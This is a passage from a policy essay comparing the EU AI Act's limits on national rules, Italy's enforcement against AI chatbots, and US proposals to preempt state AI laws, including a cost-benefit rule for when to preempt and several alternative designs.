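So Italy could legislate about AI, but mostly where it had another source of authority, such as criminal law. Hogan Lovells thinks the Commission's intervention also shows how far other countries can go. But the exchange was confidential, so their legislators have to infer the limits from what Italy changed. The intervention also meant that the Act was limiting national legislation years before its own high-risk rules were due to apply.

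### How a national alarm can spread

The Act's safeguard procedure lets one country act on a danger and can require the others to follow. Suppose an independent software company sells a hiring program across the EU, and in 2028 the Dutch authority suspects the program of marking down applicants with foreign names. The European Commission's *Article 79* and Springlex's *Article 81 Union safeguard procedure* set out most of what would happen next.

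1. The authority checks whether the program complies with the Act, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups.
2. If it doesn't comply, the authority orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the program is also on sale elsewhere, the authority tells the Commission and the other countries what it found.
3. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority provisionally restricts or bans the program in the Netherlands and notifies the others.
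4. The other authorities and the Commission have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns one of the Act's banned practices. If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified and every country must take suitable measures of its own.
5. If someone objects, the Commission consults both sides and decides within six months of the notification, or 60 days for a banned practice. Every country must act if the Commission upholds the Dutch ban. If it rejects the ban, the Netherlands must lift it.

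If no one objects, the Dutch finding therefore applies across the whole Union. No American state can extend its decisions to other states this way. When California suspended Cruise's permit, regulators elsewhere remained free to ignore the decision. The EU procedure also prevents a country from keeping competitors out on a pretext, because an unjustified ban lasts only months.

The alarm has an important gap, because an authority can use it only against high-risk systems, banned practices and breaches of the transparency duties. A companion chatbot that tells people it is a machine may break none of these rules, even if it harms some users. The cliff edge therefore limits the alarm as well as national legislation, although general product-safety law might cover part of the gap.

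As of early December 2026, no use of the procedure appears to be public. It has applied only since 2 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, and the high-risk rules do not yet apply. Some countries were also slow to designate an authority that could start the procedure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that 14 of the 27 member states had designated none by the deadline.

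### Italy's orders against three chatbots

The GDPR offers better evidence about national alarms, because Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has used it against AI companies since 2023.

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italians' data. It was worried about children and emotionally fragile users, and found that the app did not check users' ages. The order came two and a half years before Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. The Garante learned of the danger partly from press reports, but it treated companion chatbots as a risk to children long before American states did. But European authorities set up no joint inquiry into companion apps, and the Garante fined Luka €5 million only in 2025.

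The ChatGPT case moved faster. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, and ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy. The breach was already public, but the Garante also asked what legal right OpenAI had to train on personal data, a question few regulators had pursued. Within two weeks Spain had opened its own investigation and the EU's data protection authorities had formed a task force. ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April with an age check and a form people could use to object to their data being used in training.

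In January 2025 the Garante acted against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, about ten days after the release of the model that made it famous. The companies behind it had replied that EU law didn't apply to them. Other authorities began asking questions, the task force widened its work to other AI companies, and in June Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal. Italy acted early, but on public information, since DeepSeek's privacy policy said that it stored data in China.

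The Garante had less success with its penalty against OpenAI. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that it announced a €15 million fine in December 2024 for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The ruling also cancelled an order for OpenAI to run a public information campaign.

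PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) explains that the court found Italy had no right to judge OpenAI, not that the company was innocent. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the country where a company has its main EU office takes the lead in cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU office in March 2023, so any national authority could act, but it established an Irish subsidiary in 2024, before the Garante reached its decision. A company under investigation could therefore change its regulator by opening an office somewhere else.

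Italy's intervention still led OpenAI to change its service within a month, three years before the court ruled. But the ruling makes it harder for the authority that notices a problem to pursue the case to a decision. Italy could now impose an urgent measure on OpenAI for up to three months, but Ireland would normally decide what happens next.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, and they became law in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones several deadlines.

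| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| National sandboxes | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |

According to the regulation, the delay is due to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The regulation also amends the Act to ban AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse, unless the provider never intended this and has adequate safeguards. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Countries could already prosecute people who made such images. But if Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius are right, a country that wanted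 to keep the systems off its market before then had to wait for the EU to act or ask the Commission's permission.

The Omnibus also moves some supervision from national authorities to the European Commission. The Commission's AI Office alone now supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT and DeepSeek run on their makers' own models, so the AI Office would supervise them. National authorities would still supervise a companion app that a small company builds on another company's model, along with most AI in regulated products and some systems for policing and the courts.

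A national authority that suspects a company the AI Office supervises can no longer use the safeguard procedure. It must send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. Italy's Garante needed ten days to stop ChatGPT in 2023. It could still move that fast on a privacy problem, because the GDPR remains in force, but not on a breach of the AI Act alone.

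Incident reports also take a longer route. When one of these companies has a serious incident with a high-risk system, it reports to the AI Office, which must pass the information to the country where the company or its legal representative is based. If someone in Italy is harmed and the representative is in Ireland, the regulation doesn't require the office to tell Italy.

There are good reasons to centralise this work. ChatGPT is much the same product in every country, and 27 national authorities would each struggle to hire a team able to examine it. In 2021 the Commission expected enforcement of the whole Act to take between one and 25 extra staff in each country, an estimate that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought dangerously optimistic. The AI Office can also act on complaints from the public. But for some of the most widely used AI products, no other body can now enforce the Act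 if the AI Office overlooks a harm or decides not to pursue it.

### How far it differs from a moratorium

In *The executive order that proved Brussels right*, Scannell (2026) contrasts European centralisation with President Trump's order against state AI laws. In part of that order, Trump asks the Federal Trade Commission to explain how its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to AI outputs. Unlike that order and the 2025 moratorium, the EU's law replaced national rules with common ones, though these don't yet cover everything that countries can no longer regulate.

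| Kind of AI | EU rule in December 2026 | May a country add requirements for the product? |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | In force, enforced by the Commission | No |
| Banned practices | In force | Little reason to |
| Hiring software | Starts in December 2027 | No, though it may limit how employers use it |
| Car-insurance pricing | No specific duties | Probably not |

For general-purpose models, the Act stops member states from adding stricter rules and regulates the models at EU level, a design similar to the FRONTIER Act's. For car-insurance pricing, it is closer to a moratorium on national rules with no expiry date, although the GDPR and other general laws still apply.

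Hiring software falls in between. Italy's experience suggests that member states lost most of their power over such products when the Act entered into force in August 2024, 40 months before the EU's own requirements begin. That gap is longer than the three-year bar in the Great American AI Act draft. Under the American chemicals law, states regain their power when the federal agency misses its deadline, but EU member states regained none when the technical standards ran late and legislators moved the deadline.

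## Ways to get uniformity without losing the learning

Congress could let the states try several AI rules and then make the best one national. Callander and Harstad's model supports this order. In the meantime, companies would have to deal with differing rules, and the lessons may not justify that burden.

### When waiting pays

Suppose differing rules cost the country C per year and Congress waits T years before preempting them. Waiting pays if

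p × q × B × H > C × T

Here p is the chance that state experience reveals a better rule than the one Congress would pass today, and q is the chance that Congress then adopts it. B is the yearly gain from the better rule, and H is the number of years the gain lasts.

With invented figures of C = $2 billion, T = 3, p = 0.3, B = $5 billion and H = 10, waiting costs $6 billion. If q is 0.5, the expected gain is $7.5 billion, so Congress should wait. If q is 0.3, the expected gain is only $4.5 billion, so Congress should preempt now. The gain equals the cost at q = 0.4, so people who agree about how much states discover can still disagree about preemption if they differ on whether Congress would use the discovery. Congress's record of doing so is mixed. It used what states had learned about exhaust controls and mortgage terms, but the drafters who borrowed from California's SB 53 did so before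 anyone knew whether it worked.

The same arithmetic shows when to stop waiting. At q = 0.5, a fourth year costs another $2 billion and is worth it only if it raises p by at least 8 percentage points. A year of hiring data might raise p that much, but a year without an AI catastrophe probably wouldn't, because nobody could tell whether the rules had prevented one.

The rule does not account for irreversible harm. No later gain makes up for deaths that a safety requirement would have prevented. This can be a reason either to act quickly or to wait. Delay leaves everyone exposed to a danger that no state has addressed, but a weak federal ceiling removes protections that some states already provide. Congress can avoid much of this dilemma by enacting a federal minimum immediately and postponing only the bar on stricter state rules.

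The rule also treats H as fixed, although a bar on state law may be hard to lift. The case for waiting depends heavily on how quickly Congress would correct a bad ceiling. If Congress could do so within two years, waiting would gain only two years of the better rule, worth $1.5 billion at q = 0.5. If a bad ceiling would last twenty years, the gain would be $15 billion.

### Dividing authority in steps

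Bullock wants Congress to preempt state AI laws a few at a time, once it has decided how to regulate a subject. One of his examples is electricity, which cities regulated at first. States began taking over in 1907, and in 1935 Congress gave a federal agency authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales while leaving retail sales to the states. Bullock points out that if Congress had barred states from regulating electricity in the industry's first years, federal officials would have ended up licensing electricians and deciding which towns should bury their power lines.

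He recommends that a bar on state law be about as broad as the federal rules that come with it, and that it cover only categories Congress understands. For example, a federal law protecting AI whistleblowers could displace state laws on the same subject but not state laws on self-driving cars. Very broad preemption can also be reasonable if federal regulation is equally thorough, as it is for medical devices. Congress may also decide that nobody should regulate something, as it did with airline fares in 1978, but that law left in place state rules on lost luggage, airport zoning and much else.

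Most supporters of the 2025 moratorium said Congress would write federal rules later, rather than defending the moratorium as deregulation of that kind. Bullock thinks the moratorium would have made those rules less likely, because Congress would already have given away the preemption it could have traded for them.

In a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Fu and Phillips-Robins draw similar lessons from cars, food, drugs and nuclear power. When Congress has overridden state rules, it has usually put federal rules in their place, and it has rarely taken over an entire policy area. In their view, the best time to preempt seems to be after conflicting laws have begun to multiply but before they are deeply entrenched. By then companies fear a growing number of state rules more than one strict federal rule, so they will accept a compromise. When a single state is the problem, Congress should step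 in only if the state's rule is flawed and likely to become the national standard.

They also warn supporters of preemption that a national regulator can become a bottleneck. Critics say the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which both promote uniformity, slow innovation far more than safety requires.

This history shows how Congress has usually divided authority, but it can't show that dividing it faster would have worked worse. Congress also passed the 1935 act about fifty years after electricity reached the first homes. Bullock himself thinks AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within two years, so Congress would have to complete the same process many times faster. He proposes keeping preemption narrow while Congress builds up a federal regulator, whose expertise doesn't depend on how many state laws Congress displaces.

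### The case for acting early

In *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, Frazier (2025) argues that early state rules can do lasting damage. He says established companies can best afford to comply with new laws, so the laws keep newcomers out. The companies that remain have less reason to develop technology that might disrupt their own business, and because inventions build on one another, a slow year now also slows later years. Most state laws have no expiry date, and Frazier warns that laws are hard to repeal.

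People who share this view also doubt that Congress will fix the resulting problems later. Thierer told a House committee in September 2025 that Congress should act promptly to keep states' AI mandates from reaching beyond state borders. A year later, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

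Bullock accepts that premature rules can lock in a bad approach and that his method may let some harmful state laws take effect. He expects such laws to strengthen the case for preempting them, as Colorado's 2024 act did before it took effect.

Bad state laws have so far been easier to replace or amend than Frazier suggests. Colorado replaced its act before any company had to comply, and Georgia amended its mortgage law within five months. Entrenched state laws are a more serious obstacle to federal legislation, as California's privacy law was in 2022.

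In these cases, Congress has also been quicker to override state rules than to narrow federal preemption. It overrode Vermont's food labels four weeks after they became compulsory and California's spam rule before it started, both times after companies had lobbied for relief. It took six years and a financial crisis to narrow the exemption that national banks received in 2004. Companies hurt by a bad state law tend to be few and organised, while people left unprotected by a bad federal ceiling are often scattered and may not know about it. A handful of cases can't settle the matter, but they suggest that a mistaken ceiling would last longer than a mistaken state law, which favours waiting to preempt.

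### Seven designs

Congress can also design a law that reduces the burden of differing rules while keeping some of the safety learning they allow.

| Design | What it saves | What learning it keeps | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Little, unless states stop at the minimum | Nearly all | The strictest state may end up governing everyone |
| Ceiling matched to federal rules | Differences on the subjects that federal law regulates | Experiments on all other subjects | Loose wording widens it, and gaps in the federal rules last |
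| Sunset | The same as the bar it limits, for a few years | A chance to try other rules later | Congress renews the bar without new evidence |
| Waiver for one or a few states | Most of the cost of redesign, by capping the number of versions | One or a few real alternatives | Federal officials refuse or revoke it |
| Identical rules with state enforcement | Nearly all redesign | Complaints, investigations and evidence about compliance | Nobody tests a different rule |
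| Incident reports shared with states | Duplicate filings | Some early warning | States can't ask about what the reports omit |
| Federal pilot programmes | Most differences outside the test areas | Cleaner comparisons than states usually produce | Congress or the agency never runs them |

Preempting state rules only where federal rules replace them can still leave a gap if the preemption takes effect first. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns in the group's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would stop state audit requirements immediately, although the private market for federally supervised checks would take years to develop. He also fears that courts will apply the preemption to state laws protecting patients and consumers. Congress could fix the timing problem simply by letting each state rule stand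 until companies have to obey the federal rule that replaces it, much as the federal chemicals law does once the EPA has found an unreasonable risk.

Sunset clauses differ in which provisions expire. In the Great American AI Act draft, both the bar on state law and the federal transparency and audit requirements would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Supporters of the safety rules would then have to return to Congress as urgently as the companies would. The credit-reporting sunset put that pressure only on the industry, because the 1996 duties had no expiry date.

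An expiry date alone doesn't guarantee that states will get their powers back. Congress made the credit-reporting bar permanent, and eventually did the same with the Internet Tax Freedom Act's bar on taxing internet access. The Center for American Progress (2025) prefers that act to the 2025 moratorium because the act covered one well-defined activity and had a sunset.

The right length for a bar on state rules is also hard to choose. Bullock, writing in November 2025, suggests two years. He suspects that even three may be too long for AI, since OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT three years earlier. But if Carson is right about how long the audits will take to set up, a two-year bar could expire before anyone knows whether they work. A bar on state disclosure rules could reasonably be shorter than one on state audits, because companies can publish a document within months.

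Frazier has drafted a model bill that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies train and distribute AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI. A state that wanted an exception would apply to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The state's law would have to expire within 18 months, and the state would have to collect data on the law's effects and publish the findings. The bill would authorise federal grants for this research, and Frazier wants NIST to run a national clearinghouse that compares the results.

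These requirements would fix much of what makes ordinary state laws poor experiments, but the conditions for approval are so strict that few states would get to run one. A law needs a waiver only if it regulates training or distribution in a way that reaches beyond the state, yet NIST could approve it only if it had minimal effect on other states. A disclosure rule might pass, but a rule on training almost certainly would not. NIST would also have to reject a law that duplicated another state's, even though Frazier's own account of a proper experiment includes repeating it. California's car waivers worked for decades partly because the EPA had few grounds for refusing them.

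Under the design with identical rules, Congress writes the standard and states help enforce it, as they do with nutrition labels. In the late 1980s many states were considering labelling bills, and food manufacturers asked Congress to override them. State leaders feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement. Fu and Phillips-Robins explain that the George H.W. Bush administration came to support uniformity after legislators wrote tough rules that states could enforce but not change. A manufacturer could print one label for the whole country, and a state could act against a false label without waiting for the federal government. The same arrangement might have helped with mortgages before 2008, when the federal regulator did too little about the problems it knew of.

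Sharing incident reports adds little work for companies, which have to write them anyway. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the June draft as requiring reports to both federal and state regulators, whereas under the FRONTIER Act a state attorney general would have to opt in. States that all read the same federal reports add little to detection, like the ten states in the earlier example that relied on one newspaper. States are more useful if the federal government receives a warning and ignores it, because a state official can then investigate or sue. Letting states ask follow-up questions would also help them detect problems, with only some extra work for companies.

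Pilot programmes would let Congress test a rule before imposing it on everyone. A federal agency could introduce the rule in ten states a year before the rest, much as free credit reports arrived region by region, and compare the results. Utah already does something similar on a small scale through "regulatory mitigation" agreements, under which companies deploying AI work with officials on safeguards for a particular use. A Lawfare commentary that criticises most state AI bills praises these agreements. Neither approach suits rules on training frontier models, because developers can't vary training by state.

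### Dean Ball's learning period

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, has proposed a compromise between the moratorium and Bullock's step-by-step method. His *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would require developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years to publish a safety framework. Developers whose models have at least 25 million monthly users and may foreseeably attract minors would have to publish a model specification, which explains how the model is meant to behave. So would developers of language models designed mainly for children.

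In return, states could not impose new obligations concerning algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health for three years, to the extent that these regulate how developers train, evaluate or release models. States could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and general laws would stay in force. The restriction would then expire, while the federal disclosure duties would continue.

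Ball explains the reasoning behind the proposal in *Be It Enacted*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He sees little need for new liability statutes yet because courts can already compensate people harmed by AI. He believes the number and variety of state laws will hold the technology back even if the laws don't conflict. He admits that Congress can't easily decide what to preempt before it knows what policy it wants, and he calls the proposal an incremental step.

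Bullock thinks Ball strikes roughly the right balance and identifies the affected laws better than earlier proposals did. He objects to the mental health category, which he believes should cover only the use of AI for therapy or treatment. As written, the category would also block harmless or useful state laws on local problems.

For disclosure, Ball's proposal is a federal ceiling that expires after three years. For pricing and discrimination, it is closer to a moratorium because it offers no equivalent federal duties. Ball calls the three years a "learning period", but the section that creates it doesn't require anyone to study anything. The learning would have to come from lawsuits, published documents and state rules on businesses that use AI. These are still far more than the 2025 moratorium would have left. If Ball added Frazier's requirements for data and public reports and applied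 them to the surviving state rules, Congress would have some evidence to consider when the bar expired.

### Frontier-model safety

Frontier models are the best candidate for national rules, but a common standard would save developers little work at present because the California, New York and Illinois laws mostly require the same documents. Fu and Phillips-Robins tie the timing of preemption to the spread of conflicting laws, which has barely begun.

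Congress can't learn much from states about how to prevent catastrophes, which are too rare to compare. It has already learned something about compliance from xAI's thin framework and from the incident reports that California's law failed to require. The next gap may appear just as quickly and could cause irreversible harm. A federal floor with audits and shared incident reports therefore seems the best design while state laws remain so similar.

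A federal floor that states could exceed may not get through Congress, and Bullock considers one-to-one preemption a very reasonable concession in exchange for strong federal audits and reporting. The FRONTIER Act is fairly close to that. It would be a much safer deal if the ban on state rules for each subject began only when the federal duty did, covered only frontier models, and expired after a few years. Without an expiration date, Congress could be stuck with the rules it thought adequate in 2026.

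### Chatbots used by children

Differing rules on chatbots cost companies less than differing rules on training, as long as companies can comply by filtering replies. Serious harms have also occurred often enough to produce complaints and lawsuits that states can learn from.

The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* reports that some critics of preemption see states as a first line of defence against chatbots that endanger children. State officials have acted, though mostly after harms became public, while Congress has yet to pass general rules for these products. The FRONTIER Act would leave state laws protecting minors in place, including some that the June draft had put in doubt.

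Ball's mental health category would block state rules requiring developers to train chatbots differently to reduce the risk of self-harm. But his model specification would be valuable. Its annex on minors would describe protections against sexual content and self-harm, the ages the product is meant for, any parental controls, and the results of relevant tests. Congress could require these disclosures nationwide as a minimum and let states decide what protections to demand. Researchers could then compare the states' rules using documents in a common format.

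Some conflicts would still need a national rule. If two states set contradictory rules on keeping records of children's conversations, as in the earlier example, Congress could set one retention period for everyone without preempting any other rule about chatbots.

### Automated hiring decisions

States can learn the most from rules on hiring software, because employers make enough hiring decisions for researchers to measure results within a year or two. On Bullock's reading of the June draft, a similar bar enacted in 2027 could end the comparison between Colorado's and California's new rules just as the first data arrived.

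The Economic Policy Institute's *How a ban on enforcing state AI regulation harms worker power* argues that states must be able to deal with algorithmic bias. It also warns that employers use algorithms to find the lowest pay each worker will accept, and that a ban could stop states from even investigating. General discrimination and wage laws would probably still allow many investigations, but they wouldn't require companies to test software before using it. So officials would often have to wait for a complaint, and rejected applicants rarely know what the software did.

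Ball's division between developers and deployers works badly for this subject. States could make employers audit their hiring software but might not be able to make the vendor test it for bias before release. New York City made the mistake of putting duties only on employers, and a state that wanted to avoid that mistake might have to wait three years.

Uniformity would be most useful in how companies measure bias. Congress could define the impact ratio, specify how to treat applicants whose sex or race is unknown, and create one audit form for the whole country. A vendor would then run its tests once, even if Colorado required human review of a rejection and Illinois did not. Common measurements would also make it much easier to tell which state's rule worked better. They would therefore raise p in the break-even rule and lower C.
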